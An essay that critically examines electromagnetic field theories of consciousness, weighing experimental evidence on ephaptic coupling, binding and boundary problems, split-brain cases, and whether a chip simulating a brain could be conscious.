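In a field of 1 millivolt per millimetre (mV/mm), the outside voltage changes by 1 millivolt along a cell 1 millimetre long. If the inside voltage were even, the membrane voltage would shift by half a millivolt at each end. Real cells usually shift less, because current leaks out along their dendrites. Natural fields in the brain are mostly below 5 mV/mm, and a resting cortical neuron's membrane voltage has to rise by about 25 millivolts for it to fire, so these fields alone can't make it fire. McFadden accepts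 that these fields would typically not affect firing.

A small shift can still change when a neuron fires, if other inputs are already bringing it to its threshold. The change in timing is the voltage shift divided by the speed at which the cell's voltage is rising. Anastassiou, Perin and Markram (2011), in *Ephaptic coupling of cortical neurons*, written with Koch, give the example of a cell that takes 100 milliseconds to rise by the last 10 millivolts. A shift of 0.5 millivolts makes it fire earlier by

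0.5 mV ÷ (10 mV / 100 ms) = 5 ms.

If a stronger input produced the same rise in 5 milliseconds, the cell would fire only 0.25 milliseconds earlier. Fields should therefore have the largest effect on cells that approach their threshold slowly.

A small shift can also matter if many cells share it. Suppose each of 100,000 cells has a 2 per cent chance of firing in the next few milliseconds, and a field raises this to 2.1 per cent. Nobody could detect the change by watching one cell, but the group would produce about 2,100 spikes instead of 2,000. Chance alone would typically change the total by only about 44 if the cells varied independently.

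### Applying fields to slices of cortex

Slices of ferret visual cortex produce a slow rhythm like that of deep sleep, in which active periods alternate with silent ones. Fröhlich and McCormick (2010), in *Endogenous electric fields may guide neocortical network activity*, applied weak fields to such slices. According to *Effects of weak transcranial alternating current stimulation on brain activity*, steady fields of 0.5 to 4 mV/mm sped up the rhythm by shortening the silent periods. Fields that alternated at the rhythm's frequency made it more regular. In Fröhlich and McCormick's computer model, these effects came from a tiny shift acting on many connected neurons at once.

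They also recorded the slice's activity and immediately applied a field calculated from it. The rhythm strengthened when the field reinforced the activity and weakened when the field opposed it. This is good evidence that neurons and their field influence each other, although electrodes supplied the field in this experiment.

Anastassiou and Koch's team examined single cells in slices of rat cortex. They placed up to 12 electrodes in and around the cells and blocked the synapses with drugs, so that any effect had to come from the field. A field of about 3 mV/mm shifted the membrane voltage by only about 0.15 millivolts. The team then injected enough current to make 25 cells fire two to four times a second. Adding a field did not change the number of spikes, but the spikes tended to occur at a particular point in the field's cycle. When the team recorded from four neighbouring cells at once,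 a 1 Hz field shifted the spikes of all four towards the same timing.

The field strength needed to affect spike timing depended heavily on frequency. At 1 Hz, 0.74 mV/mm was enough. At 30 Hz, the lowest frequency usually counted as gamma, it took about 5.6 mV/mm, slightly above the usual natural range. This is awkward for McFadden, who relies on the synchronous gamma activity that accompanies perception. Fast rhythms also tend to produce weaker fields than slow ones.

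Anastassiou and colleagues showed in slices that electric fields of natural strength can change spike timing when an experimenter applies them. *The goo that binds us*, a defence of field theories, goes slightly further, citing experiments on slices as proof that the brain's own fields change spike timing. In a working brain, synaptic inputs make a neuron's voltage fluctuate much more than a field does, and they follow the same rhythms as the field, so the field's own contribution is very hard to isolate.

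### Neurons that use each other's fields

The clearest natural case in mammals comes from the cerebellum. In *Ephaptic Coupling Promotes Synchronous Firing of Cerebellar Purkinje Cells*, Han, Guo and colleagues (2018) recorded from Purkinje cells, which carry signals out of the cerebellum's cortex. In awake mice, many neighbouring cells fired within a millisecond of each other, and this synchrony didn't require chemical synapses or direct electrical connections between them. Han and colleagues found that a spike in one cell changed the voltage outside its neighbours' axons enough to open sodium channels there.

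*Sometimes extracellular recordings fail for good reasons* describes a model in which two Purkinje cells synchronized through the electric field only if their sodium channels were concentrated at the start of the axon, as they are in real cells. When the channels were spread evenly, the cells fired but produced no field outside themselves. Norton, Lackey and colleagues (2025) found in *Structural and functional evidence for ephaptic control of Purkinje cell spike timing* that about 50 inhibitory cells contribute to the basket of fibres around this part of the axon. When these cells fire together, their combined field delays the Purkinje cell's spikes.

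*Two Forms of Electrical Transmission Between Neurons* reports that fields act as strongly as synapses in only a few systems. One is in fish, where a field helps set how strong a stimulus must be to trigger an escape.

These results show that the brain's own fields influence its neurons, at least in the cerebellum. But the cerebellum's activity seems to be unconscious, so a field that influences neurons is not necessarily conscious. This is consistent with McFadden's theory, which also requires the information to reach the areas that control reports and voluntary actions.

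### Waves that cross a cut

Chiang and colleagues (2019), in *Slow periodic activity in the longitudinal hippocampal slice can self-propagate non-synaptically*, studied a stronger effect in mice. The hippocampus, a structure involved in memory, produces slow waves during deep sleep, and slices of it produce similar waves in a dish. The waves travelled along the slice at about 0.1 metres per second and continued at the same speed when the researchers blocked chemical synapses and the direct connections between cells.

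The researchers then cut the slice in two. *Shocking discovery reveals that the brain can communicate wirelessly* quotes them as saying that they separated the pieces, put them back together and checked under a microscope that a gap remained. Activity on one side still set off activity on the other. In *Neural WiFi*, Durand, who led the work, reports that this happened across gaps of up to 0.4 millimetres. He also rules out drifting ions and signalling molecules because they would move too slowly.

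In its other test, the team used a kind of clamp that measured the field at one place and applied an opposite field to hold it at zero. The wave stopped there. This is much better evidence than a correlation between fields and firing, because the researchers changed the field and the neurons' activity changed with it.

Durand concludes that fields can excite neurons, whereas Anastassiou's team found that fields changed only the timing of spikes. The two results are compatible if the hippocampal cells Durand studied were already close to firing. Cells in the hippocampus are also packed more tightly than in most of the cortex, which makes their combined field stronger.

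Similar effects occur in cortex. In *Modulation of intercolumnar synchronization by endogenous electric fields in cerebral cortex*, Rebollo, Telenczuk and colleagues (2021) found that a slow rhythm on one side of a cut influenced the rhythm on the other, but only if the layers of the two pieces lined up. This would be expected if the cells act as small dipoles, since a field most affects cells that lie along it.

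*Subthreshold Oscillating Waves in Neural Tissue Propagate by Volume Conduction* reports that faster waves, at 5 to 50 Hz, crossed a complete cut in six hippocampal slices. These waves were too weak to make cells fire, so they don't contradict the finding that fast fields have little effect on spikes.

In the cut-slice experiment, a slow wave crossed a 0.4-millimetre gap. Hunt and MacIver consider this proof that fields alone can carry meaningful information in both directions, but nobody showed that the wave carried a message about anything. The gap was also several hundred times shorter than a human brain, so these experiments support local influence but not direct influence across the whole brain.

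### A channel that resists the field

In 2025 a team in South Korea identified a molecule that controls how much a field affects a neuron. An early version of the work, *Unilateral ephaptic program underlying sweetness dominance* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2023), describes bristles on a fruit fly's mouthparts in which a sweet-sensing neuron lies beside a bitter-sensing one. When the team added sugar to a bitter liquid, the bitter-sensing neuron fired less. This still happened when they blocked the sweet-sensing neuron's synapses, but not when they stopped it from firing. Activating the sweet-sensing neuron with light, without any sugar, also made the bitter-sensing neuron fire less.

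The sweet-sensing neuron inhibited the bitter-sensing one, but not the reverse, although one would expect each to inhibit the other and the bitter-sensing neuron, which is about twice as large, to have the greater effect. A channel called HCN protected the sweet-sensing neuron. When a field makes the membrane voltage more negative, this channel opens and lets positive ions in, which cancels the change. When Lee and colleagues removed the channel, the inhibition went both ways, and flies became much less attracted to sugar mixed with caffeine. In the final paper, *An evolutionarily conserved cation channel tunes the sensitivity of gustatory neurons* (2025), they added that a human version of the channel, HCN2, could replace the fly's.

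McFadden takes this as a sign that field communication in the brain is very old, and suggests that human neurons use HCN2 to read information from the conscious field. The experiment gives limited support to either idea. The neurons were in taste bristles, outside the brain, and the channel helped a neuron resist the field rather than read it. The human channel also worked in flies, which shows that the two proteins function alike, but not that human neurons use theirs for the same purpose. The study does show that evolution can adjust a neuron's sensitivity to fields, which McFadden's account of conscious and unconscious processing requires.

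### Are fields more stable than the neurons behind a memory?

The neurons that hold a memory for a few seconds can change from one trial to the next, even when the memory is the same. In *Beyond dimension reduction* (2022), Dimitris Pinotsis and Earl Miller argue that the electric field stays stable while the neurons change. Their 2023 paper, *In vivo ephaptic coupling allows memory network formation*, concludes that the field also controls the neurons.

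Both papers use recordings from two monkeys that had to remember which of six positions a target had appeared in, wait 750 milliseconds and then look there. Each monkey had 32 electrodes recording local field potentials in each of two areas that control eye movements. Pinotsis and Miller used one mathematical model to estimate the neurons' activity from these recordings, and another to calculate the field that this activity would produce.

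A stable field is not very surprising, because it combines the signals of many cells. If 100 neurons vary independently, their average varies only a tenth as much as each neuron does. Similarly, a party's share of the vote can stay the same while many voters change their minds, but the share doesn't control the voters. The field's stability could be useful to the brain, but the finding alone doesn't show that neurons respond to the field. Pinotsis said in Trafton's article *Neurons Are Fickle. Electric Fields Are More Reliable for Information* that the team was still investigating whether information flows from the field to individual neurons.

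The 2023 paper tries to answer it by comparing two models. In the simpler one, the neurons' average membrane voltage V changes according to

dV/dt = −V/τ + K∗f(V) + U.

The first term makes the voltage decay with time constant τ, K gives the strength of the connections, f converts voltage into firing, and U is input from elsewhere. The other model replaces f(V) with f(V + Vₑ), where Vₑ is the voltage outside the cells, so that the field affects firing. Pinotsis and Miller report that this model fit the recordings better. But they calculated the field from the activity, so adding it changes the shape of the model's response to V. The better fit might only mean that the original f was slightly wrong.

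They also used Granger causality, a statistical test of whether the past of one signal improves predictions of another that are based on the second signal's own past. A falling barometer helps to predict rain in this sense without causing it. The test can also mislead when one signal is less noisy than the other, because the less noisy signal may be the better record of a process that drives both. A calculated field that averages over many neurons is likely to be the less noisy signal.

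Hunt and MacIver say the 2023 paper shows that ephaptic coupling plays a causal role in memory. Its evidence is much weaker than Durand's because Pinotsis and Miller never changed a field. Researchers could test their conclusion by applying a weak field with the pattern for one position while a monkey remembers another. If the field controls the neurons, the monkey should sometimes look towards the wrong position.

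### Metal and mica in the visual cortex

Some of the oldest experiments interfered directly with the brain's fields, with very little effect. In 1951 Karl Lashley, Kao Liang Chow and Josephine Semmes placed strips of gold foil and gold pins in the visual cortex of monkeys. Metal conducts far better than brain tissue, so it should have short-circuited the currents that Köhler thought corresponded to perceived shapes. The monkeys' vision seemed unaffected. The researchers concluded that such currents were "not an important factor in cerebral integration" (quoted in Hunt and MacIver).

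In 1955 Roger Sperry and colleagues did more extensive experiments on cats, inserting many tantalum wires into the visual cortex of some and plates of mica, an insulator, into that of others. The cats lost little of their ability to distinguish similar shapes.

Köhler did not accept either result as a refutation. He argued that the currents would rearrange themselves around the metal and leave much of their pattern intact. He also thought that any theory would have trouble explaining how well Sperry's cats had performed after so much damage.

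The physics partly supports him. When current flows past a round metal pin lying across its path, the pin's effect on the field decreases with the square of the distance. At five radii from the pin's centre, the field differs from its original value by at most 4 per cent, so a few pins would barely change most of the field. Mica plates are harder to dismiss, because a plate blocks current over a region about as wide as itself.

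Köhler's point about distance is a better defence than MacIver's objection to Lashley's test. MacIver argues that the test overlooked that the brain's slow fields permeate the whole tissue, so metal at the surface couldn't remove them. But some of the metal was inside the cortex, and metal distorts slow fields as well as fast ones.

These experiments are strong evidence against a theory in which seeing a shape requires an undisturbed current across the visual cortex. They are weaker evidence against ephaptic coupling, which mostly acts over fractions of a millimetre and could have continued between the plates. They also pose a problem for any theory that identifies an experience with the exact form of a field, because the metal must have changed that form to some extent and so should have changed the experience. An animal can't report a subtle change, but many patients have metal electrodes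 in their brains, including those who took part in the Cogitate experiment, and they don't generally say that the world looks different because of them.

### Scanners and weak currents

People think normally inside MRI scanners, even though the magnetic field there is often 3 tesla, trillions of times stronger than the fields MEG detects from the brain.

Most of this field is steady, so it has little effect on neurons. A steady magnetic field does not push on a charge at rest, and it pushes only weakly on slowly moving ions. The scanner also emits radio waves, at about 128 million cycles per second in a 3-tesla machine. Their electric field reverses about every 4 billionths of a second, which is far too fast for a neuron's channels to open in response. Only the scanner's switching fields, which change about a thousand times a second, come close to affecting nerves. Manufacturers limit these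 fields because they can make muscles twitch.

McFadden similarly answers that such fields do not match the brain's own rhythms and so cannot form coherent thoughts. This suits his theory, because he counts only field information that influences neurons. Pockett denies any such influence, so she needs another reason why the scanner leaves experience unchanged. She could say that a uniform field preserves the spatial pattern because it adds the same amount everywhere, but that would not cover the switching fields, which vary from place to place.

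Transcranial magnetic stimulation, in which a coil beside the head produces a brief magnetic pulse, affects thought and perception. The pulses typically produce electric fields of around 100 mV/mm, at least twenty times stronger than most of the brain's own. Fields this strong make neurons fire directly, so we can learn little from them about what weak fields do. McFadden nevertheless cites the technique as evidence that the brain's own fields influence its neurons, and describes the two kinds of field as similar in strength.

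Weak currents through the scalp are a fairer comparison. In 2018 Mihály Vöröslakos and colleagues found, using rats and human cadavers, that about three-quarters of the current was lost in the skin, soft tissue and skull. They also found that it took a field of about 1 mV/mm to affect neurons' firing immediately. Producing that field in people would take roughly 4 to 6 milliamps at the scalp, while most studies use 1 or 2.

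Matthew Krause and colleagues nevertheless found an effect at lower strengths. In 2019 they applied alternating currents to the scalps of awake monkeys, producing fields well below 1 mV/mm, while recording from single neurons deep in the brain. The neurons' spikes shifted towards a particular point in the current's cycle, though the neurons fired no more often. This agrees with the results from rat slices, and it doesn't contradict Vöröslakos's findings, because a small bias in timing can be detected across thousands of spikes even when no immediate effect is visible. The same group later found that the effect persisted when they numbed the scalp, which suggests the current wasn't acting through nerves in the skin.

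In 2022 Krause, Pedro Vieira and Christopher Pack showed that the current's effect also depends on what the neurons are already doing. If a neuron's spikes were only loosely tied to the brain's own rhythm, the current made them more regular. If they were closely tied to it, a weak current usually made them less regular, because the two rhythms competed. These experiments offer field theorists some encouragement, since fields weaker than the brain's own changed spike timing in awake primates. But synaptic input often outweighs a competing field, and people who receive such currents mostly notice tingling skin.

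### From influencing neurons to being experience

The evidence suggests that fields very likely influence when some neurons fire, which counts against Pockett's view that they have no such effect. It does not show that a field is an experience, since temperature and hormones also influence firing and few people would identify either with consciousness. Whether a chip would have to reproduce the field's influence depends on how much that influence contributes to what the brain does.

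Pockett has proposed a more direct test, in which researchers would cancel the field in one part of the brain without changing how the neurons fire, and see whether the experience changes. If an experience is a pattern in the field, it should disappear when the pattern does.

Durand's clamp cancelled the field in a small piece of tissue, but the main obstacle is that this also stopped the neurons' activity. To compensate, an experimenter would have to inject a correcting current into each affected cell. Electrodes also couldn't remove the field completely. As long as ions cross membranes, current must return through the surrounding fluid, and because the fluid has resistance, that current produces a voltage difference. Researchers could cancel the field averaged over many cells, but not the field right beside each membrane.

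Suppose they managed this well enough in a person's visual cortex, and the firing changed and the person stopped seeing. Neuron-based theories would also predict this result, so it would not favour a field theory.

If the firing stayed the same and the person reported seeing normally, the result would count against McFadden's theory, because he thinks the field helps to produce such reports. Pockett could keep her theory, because on her view the neurons that produce speech could go on describing an experience that had vanished. Her test could therefore refute her theory only if she accepted the person's report as evidence, and it is hard to see what other evidence there could be.

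The most striking result would be for a person to report that part of the scene had disappeared while the neurons in the corresponding part of the visual cortex fired exactly as before. The cells that produce speech must then have received different input that did not come through the visual cortex's spikes, so the field would have to have affected other neurons directly. This would strongly support McFadden's claim that fields help to produce reports of experience, and it would contradict Pockett's claim that they have no effects. It would not prove that the field was the experience, since the field might only have carried a signal that other neurons needed to produce the experience.

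## Can a field explain why experience is unified and bounded?

Field theorists identify the brain's electromagnetic field with experience mainly because a field seems to be unified in the way experience is. McFadden wrote in 2025 that the binding problem disappears once we accept that experience is in that field, because electromagnetic fields are "always unified".

### What a field contains at one point

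McFadden claims that every point in the brain's field integrates trillions of bits of information. But six numbers fully describe an electromagnetic field at one point and one moment, as Percy and colleagues note: three for the electric part and three for the magnetic part. If each number could take 1,000 distinguishable values, the point would hold

6 × log₂ 1,000 ≈ 60 bits.

As with McFadden's field gate, it is impossible to tell from these numbers which sources produced them. His comparison with gravity has the same problem. A person's weight depends on the mass of the whole Earth, but nobody could work out from that weight how much of the mass is in the core.

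McFadden also points out that a thousand people in a thousand places can watch the same programme on their phones, so the whole programme must be available at each place. But to recover the picture, a phone has to record many values one after another. This is integration over time, which McFadden says can't produce experience when logic gates do it.

Another version of McFadden's argument relies on photons, the particles of light. He says that each photon can carry up to 10 bits, and that any charged particle in the brain could absorb any of the trillions of photons there. But being able to absorb any one of these photons doesn't mean that a particle has received the information in all of them.

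The information is more plausibly in the pattern across the whole field. But theorists who say this still have to explain what unites the field's values at different places, just as neuron-based theorists have to explain what unites the firing of different cells.

### Why adding fields together does not bind features

In *The goo that binds us* (June 2026), Tam Hunt gives a different argument. He says that the fields from brain areas that process colour, shape and motion overlap, and the combined field represents all these features at once. On this view, the brain needs no special mechanism to bind them.

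Suppose someone sees a red square beside a green circle, and at some point in the brain the cells for "red", "square", "green" and "circle" contribute 4, 3, 2 and 1 to the field. If they all fire in step, the total is 10. In this simplified case, a green square beside a red circle activates the same four groups, so the total is again 10. The totals also match at every other point, because the same cells are active in the same places. Overlap alone therefore can't show which colour goes with which shape.

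If the cells for one object instead fire half a cycle after the cells for the other, their contributions have opposite signs. The red square and green circle then give (4 + 3) − (2 + 1) = 4, while the green square and red circle give (2 + 3) − (4 + 1) = 0. The field now distinguishes the two displays, but only because the neurons' timing has already grouped the features.

Fields add in this way because Maxwell's equations are linear in ordinary materials. If one set of currents produces a field E₁ and another produces E₂, together they produce E₁ + E₂, and neither field alters the other. This limits what a field can compute by itself. For example, it can't act as an AND gate, which responds only when both inputs are on. A linear system's response to both inputs is the sum of its responses to each one, so if each alone produces 0, both together also produce 0. Adding more linear stages doesn't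 help, because the combined system is still linear.

McFadden's field version of the gate works because its receiver has a threshold. The field adds the inputs, and the receiver turns the total into a yes or no. In the brain, voltage-gated channels in the neurons' membranes provide the threshold. McFadden describes interference as analogue computation, which is fair for addition and related operations, such as splitting a signal into its frequencies. But any step that needs a threshold takes place in the neurons, and would do so even if the field were not conscious.

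Hunt suggests that different frequencies in the brain's field interact nonlinearly. But his equation for an electric field E in brain tissue is

∇²E − μσ ∂E/∂t − με ∂²E/∂t² = 0,

where σ is the tissue's conductivity and μ and ε are its magnetic and electric properties. Every term is proportional to E, so one frequency can't change another. The frequencies could affect each other through the membranes, where Hunt does mention nonlinear conditions, but then the neurons would again be doing the work.

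### Why brain waves are not like light waves

The wavelength of an electromagnetic wave is its speed divided by its frequency. For a 40 Hz wave in a vacuum, this is

300,000 km/s ÷ 40 per second = 7,500 km.

Brain tissue slows the wave greatly. At Hunt's figure of about 50 kilometres per second, the wavelength would be roughly 1 kilometre, still thousands of times the width of a brain. A change in the field would cross a 15-centimetre brain in about 3 microseconds, or about one eight-thousandth of a 40 Hz cycle. (Hunt's article gives 3 milliseconds at one point, which is a thousand times too long.)

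The field at any moment is therefore almost exactly what the brain's currents at that moment would produce if they were steady. Physicists call such a field quasi-static. Slower patterns do travel across the cortex, but they move like a wave in a stadium crowd, with neurons in one place after another becoming active and the field changing with them.

This helps McFadden's theory in one respect, because the whole field reflects the brain's activity at practically the same moment. His link between synchrony and strong fields also still holds. But "interference" here means only addition and cancellation. Two beams of light produce bright and dark bands because one has travelled a fraction of a wavelength further than the other, and no two paths in the brain differ enough in length for that. McFadden's comparison with a hologram fails because a hologram records such bands.

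A quasi-static field has no lasting state of its own, which is another problem for McFadden's idea that new signals combine with the existing field. The field disappears almost at once when the currents stop, so any memory must be in the neurons that keep producing the field.

### The photon's point of view

McFadden argues that the brain's field would seem unified in its photons' frame of reference. He says that in this frame no space or time separates the particle that emits a photon from the one that absorbs it, and that consciousness is what integrated information feels like in the same frame.

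The argument draws on a real result. According to special relativity, if a time t passes between two events on a moving clock's journey, the clock itself records

t√(1 − v²/c²),

where v is its speed and c is the speed of light. The result approaches zero as v approaches c. But an object's own frame is one in which it is at rest, and light travels at c in every frame, so a photon has no such frame. The formula doesn't describe a point of view from which the whole brain is in one place.

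The argument would also apply too widely, because light travelling from a lamp to a wall would be just as unified as light in a brain. And if the field had no spatial extent from the inside, it's hard to see how it could contain the left and right sides of a visual scene.

### The field as a single object

Field theorists could give up all these claims and still say that the brain's field is one physical thing, whereas its neurons are many. Percy and colleagues regard this as a natural match for the unity of experience. Neither the linearity of fields nor the fact that neurons do the computing affects this argument. But Percy and colleagues acknowledge that physicists still disagree about whether fields are objects in their own right. A field might instead be a convenient description of something else, much as "ocean wave" describes moving water.

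Even if fields are real objects, unity does not distinguish the electromagnetic field from matter. In *An integration of integrated information theory with fundamental physics*, Barrett explains that modern physics has one fundamental field for each kind of particle. Every electron in the universe is a ripple in the same electron field, so neurons are also made of unified fields.

Barrett prefers the electromagnetic field because, he argues, it is the only field with complex patterns at the scale of a brain. Like McFadden, he rules out the nuclear forces because of their short range. He adds that gravity only attracts and so can't form complex structures alone, and that the fields of matter have little structure above the scale of single particles. This argument is reasonable, but it depends on the field's structure rather than its unity.

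The electromagnetic field extends throughout the universe. If being part of the same field were enough to unite two experiences, everyone would share a single mind.

### Where one experience ends

The boundary problem is to explain why an experience ends where it does even though the physical medium extends further. The physicist Erwin Schrödinger asked in 1951 why unified consciousness occurs at the level of a person's body rather than a single cell or a whole country. The philosopher Gregg Rosenberg set out the problem in detail in 1998, but few researchers have taken it up. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023), in *Don’t forget the boundary problem!*, searched a research database and found 92 papers on the binding problem and consciousness, but only five on the boundary problem.

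In McFadden's theory, as Percy and colleagues summarise it, an experience includes the contributions of all the neural networks whose fields are strong and synchronous enough to stand out from the background. The electric field of a small dipole falls with the cube of distance, so it is a thousand times weaker at ten times the distance.

But a field that fades has no exact edge. McFadden could draw a line where it becomes too weak to affect neurons, but that point varies, because a neuron close to firing responds to a weaker field than others do. He could instead accept a fuzzy edge, since the limits of what someone is aware of often seem fuzzy. However, a toothache might then be partly one person's and partly their neighbour's, which is harder to accept.

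Gómez-Emilsson and Percy, who also worked on the 2025 review of field theories, want an exact boundary. They look for it in topology, the study of features that survive stretching and bending, such as the hole in a ring. Suppose two equal positive charges are side by side. The field lines from each charge bend away from the other and never cross the plane halfway between them. The field changes smoothly across this plane, yet the plane separates the two sets of lines exactly, as a ridge divides rain between two valleys.

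Gómez-Emilsson and Percy propose a stronger kind of division, in which part of the field closes on itself and traps energy of certain frequencies. They suggest such a pocket might be several centimetres across and last a few milliseconds. In their proposal, each pocket has its own point of view, and a person's stream of experience is a series of pockets linked by memory.

Closed patterns in the field would give experience exact boundaries, but the physics is doubtful. Fields add without altering each other, so a closed pattern in one field can't keep another out the way charges in the walls of a metal box can. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy's examples of closed fields include knotted beams of light and light trapped by internal reflection. Such structures normally need a space at least roughly as large as the wavelength, and at 40 Hz a brain is thousands of times too small.

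Nobody has found such a pocket in a brain. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy propose mapping the brain's field to find closed regions and then disrupting them with electromagnetic pulses. If a pocket is the boundary of an experience, they expect the disruption to briefly interrupt consciousness, not just change what the person is conscious of.

Transcranial magnetic stimulation produces fields much stronger than the brain's own, and people usually stay conscious. This is evidence against the proposal, but it isn't decisive, because a pulse lasts less than a millisecond and might destroy one pocket but leave a gap too short to notice. Repeated pulses aimed at a known pocket would be a better test.

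### Barrett's attempt to measure integration in a field

Barrett would draw the boundary by measuring information. Integrated information theory has a measure, Φ (phi), of how much information a whole system generates beyond what its parts generate. But Φ applies to networks of separate elements, so someone has to decide what counts as an element.

The amount of information in a system can depend on how we describe it. A photodiode, a simple light sensor, holds 1 bit if we treat it as a switch that is either on or off. We would get other amounts if we described its electromagnetic field or the states of the electrons in its wire. Barrett argues that the amount of consciousness in a system can't depend on how an observer describes it, so he proposes measuring the information in the field itself.

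The existing measure can't do this because, as *Simultaneity of consciousness with physical reality* explains, its maximum tends to infinity in a continuous field unless someone specifies how finely to divide the field. Giulio Tononi, who created integrated information theory, and Koch conceded the point but replied that space and time may not be continuous. According to *Conscious Causality, Observer–Observed Simultaneity, and the Problem of Time*, the theory's creators accepted Barrett's criticism but not his electromagnetic proposal.

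Barrett adopts the theory's rule that a mind exists wherever integrated information reaches a local maximum. Two people would each have a mind, but there would be no larger mind containing both. This is a clear principle for both unity and boundaries, but Barrett doesn't supply a formula for integrated information and only speculates that one based on thermodynamic entropy might work. Until someone finds a formula, nobody can calculate where the maxima are. A formula that measures how a field's present state affects its next state would also have to include the brain's currents, because a quasi-static field follows them.

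### Split-brain patients

Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the main bundle of nerve fibres between the brain's hemispheres. Afterwards, patients often can't name something they see only on the left, because the right hemisphere receives the image but the left usually controls speech.

In 2020 McFadden treated cutting the fibres between the hemispheres as a division of consciousness. On his account, the cut breaks the chains of synchronous neurons that relay conscious information across the brain, so each hemisphere keeps its own.

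By 2023, McFadden was citing newer studies in which split-brain patients could respond with either hand to things on either side. He concluded that their vision is split but their consciousness remains unified, and wrote that his theory predicts this because the brain still has a single electromagnetic field.

Split-brain surgery leaves the hemispheres side by side in the same conducting fluid, so their field is still continuous. If a continuous field is enough for one mind, these patients have one. If unity needs relays of neurons, they may have two, but then connections between neurons explain unity, as many neuron-based theories already say. If the field theory can explain both outcomes, neither supports it. McFadden notes that some indirect connections survive the surgery, which makes integrated information theory's prediction unclear, but they make his own 2020 prediction unclear for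 the same reason.

On the topological view, whether a split brain has one stream of experience or two depends on whether a closed pocket of the electromagnetic field still spans both hemispheres. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy identify a person's continuing experience with the one pocket that includes the output of immediate memory. They argue that there can be only one because a piece of electromagnetic activity can't be in two closed pockets at once. But they also allow smaller pockets inside larger ones, and anything in the smaller pocket is then in both, so their proposal doesn't guarantee a single stream of experience even in an ordinary brain.

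### Two people side by side and a toaster

When two people stand close together, their brains' fields overlap, though very weakly. According to Gómez-Emilsson and Percy, McFadden has argued that the conducting fluid around the brain shields it from outside fields. They infer that his theory would predict a single merged mind if someone could safely remove this shield or connect two brains' fields.

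Distance alone can't explain why two people's experiences don't normally merge. If two people touch foreheads, the fronts of their brains are about 3 centimetres apart, whereas the front and back of one brain are about 15 centimetres apart. Skull and skin weaken the fields between the two heads, but the front and back of one brain are also too far apart for their fields to affect each other much directly. On McFadden's 2020 account, the front and back of a brain share an experience because neurons relay synchronous activity between them. No neurons connect the two heads, so on this account the boundary between two people's experiences depends on where the nerve fibres end.

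Gómez-Emilsson and Percy can say that each person has a separate pocket. They think two pockets might merge in principle, but that bringing the relevant parts of two brains close enough would probably destroy the mechanisms that produce the pockets. They also think it might make more sense to call the result of such a merger a new mind.

McFadden's reasons for excluding toasters are weaker than they seem, because a toaster's field can affect what the toaster does. Many toasters hold the bread down with an electromagnet and release it when the magnet switches off. These toasters would count as conscious if a field only had to influence the machine's behaviour, so McFadden has to rely on their fields being too simple to represent anything.

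That requires a measure of a field's complexity, which he has not chosen. Percy and colleagues list several possibilities, including the richness of the field's frequencies, the complexity of its spatial pattern and its unpredictability over time. Unpredictability can't be enough, because a faulty toaster that sparks at random has a less predictable field than a working one but is presumably no closer to consciousness.

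Barrett accepts that minute amounts of consciousness may exist throughout the universe. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy accept that every closed pocket of a field has a point of view, however simple and brief, and they find this no stranger than a human body having 30 trillion cells. If a toaster's field contained such pockets, each would have a momentary experience. But the toaster would have no lasting stream of experience, because it has no memory to link one pocket to the next.

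## What these views say about computers that run brain-equivalent software

Unlike a toaster, a computer might one day run brain-equivalent software, a program that reproduces a brain's information processing closely enough to give the same behaviour. A machine running it would complain of toothache and insist that the pain was real. Most theories that identify experience with a brain's field imply that it would be mistaken. The argument has two premises:

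1. Conscious experience is, or requires, a certain physical process.
2. A conventional chip running a brain simulation calculates that process without undergoing it.

If both are true, the chip is not conscious, however exact its behaviour.

The philosopher John Searle supported the second premise in 1980 by pointing out that a computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet. But some simulations do reproduce what they simulate. For example, a program that simulates a pocket calculator really adds numbers. Searle's example therefore supports the premise only if experience is more like rain than like addition, and functionalists deny that it is.

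### A 40 Hz rhythm on a conventional chip

Suppose a chip simulates 1,000 neurons at one hundredth of real speed. Each step of the simulation covers 0.1 milliseconds of brain time and takes the chip 10 milliseconds. Within a step, the chip updates the neurons one at a time, spending 10 microseconds on each.

On this chip, one cycle of a simulated 40 Hz rhythm lasts 2.5 seconds, so the stored numbers that make up the rhythm rise and fall 0.4 times a second. If all 1,000 model neurons fire in the same time step, their spikes are simultaneous in the simulation, but the chip writes the last one about 10 milliseconds after the first. In a brain, spikes spread over 10 milliseconds would span two-fifths of a 40 Hz cycle, too much to count as precisely synchronized.

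The chip's electromagnetic field is even less like a brain's. Synchronous firing makes a brain's field much stronger, but the chip does roughly the same amount of switching whether or not its model neurons are in phase, so synchrony barely changes its field. The chip's field depends mostly on its clock and wiring. At a billion ticks per second, the clock ticks 10,000 times while the chip updates one neuron. Moving the stored numbers elsewhere in memory would change the field without changing anything in the simulation.

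The chip's electrical activity doesn't follow the size of a change in the simulated voltage. In binary, going from 7 to 8 changes four digits (0111 becomes 1000), but going from 8 to 9 changes only one. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) cites the philosopher Corey Maley, who sees this as the main difference between digital and analogue machines. In an analogue machine, a physical quantity such as a voltage grows and shrinks with whatever it represents.

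Programmers could add the brain's field to the simulation. The software would calculate the voltage outside each model neuron and slightly shift the timing of its spikes, as ephaptic coupling does in the brain. Percy and colleagues accept that a computer can simulate a field's behaviour, at least approximately. But they point out that field theories explain experience by the physical nature of fields, which a simulated field doesn't have. Their argument therefore applies even if the software leaves nothing out.

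### The functionalist reply

Functionalists can reply that the chip does undergo the rhythm, because they take a gamma rhythm to be a pattern of causes and effects between excitatory and inhibitory cells. They can say the chip's memory really contains this pattern, because the stored values for excitatory cells change those for inhibitory cells. The rhythm is slower and occurs in a different material, but on this view it is the same rhythm, just as a tune stays the same when someone plays it slowly on another instrument. Functionalists also argue from imagined cases in which engineers replace neurons one by one, but this reply depends only on a claim about what a rhythm is.

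The reply works well against theories based on synchrony. According to Crick and Koch, and to Fries, spikes that arrive together matter because the receiving cell adds them up before their effects leak away. The chip writes these spikes one after another, but it adds them all to the receiving cell's voltage before computing that cell's next step. They have the same effect as simultaneous spikes, so the chip reproduces everything that synchrony does in the brain.

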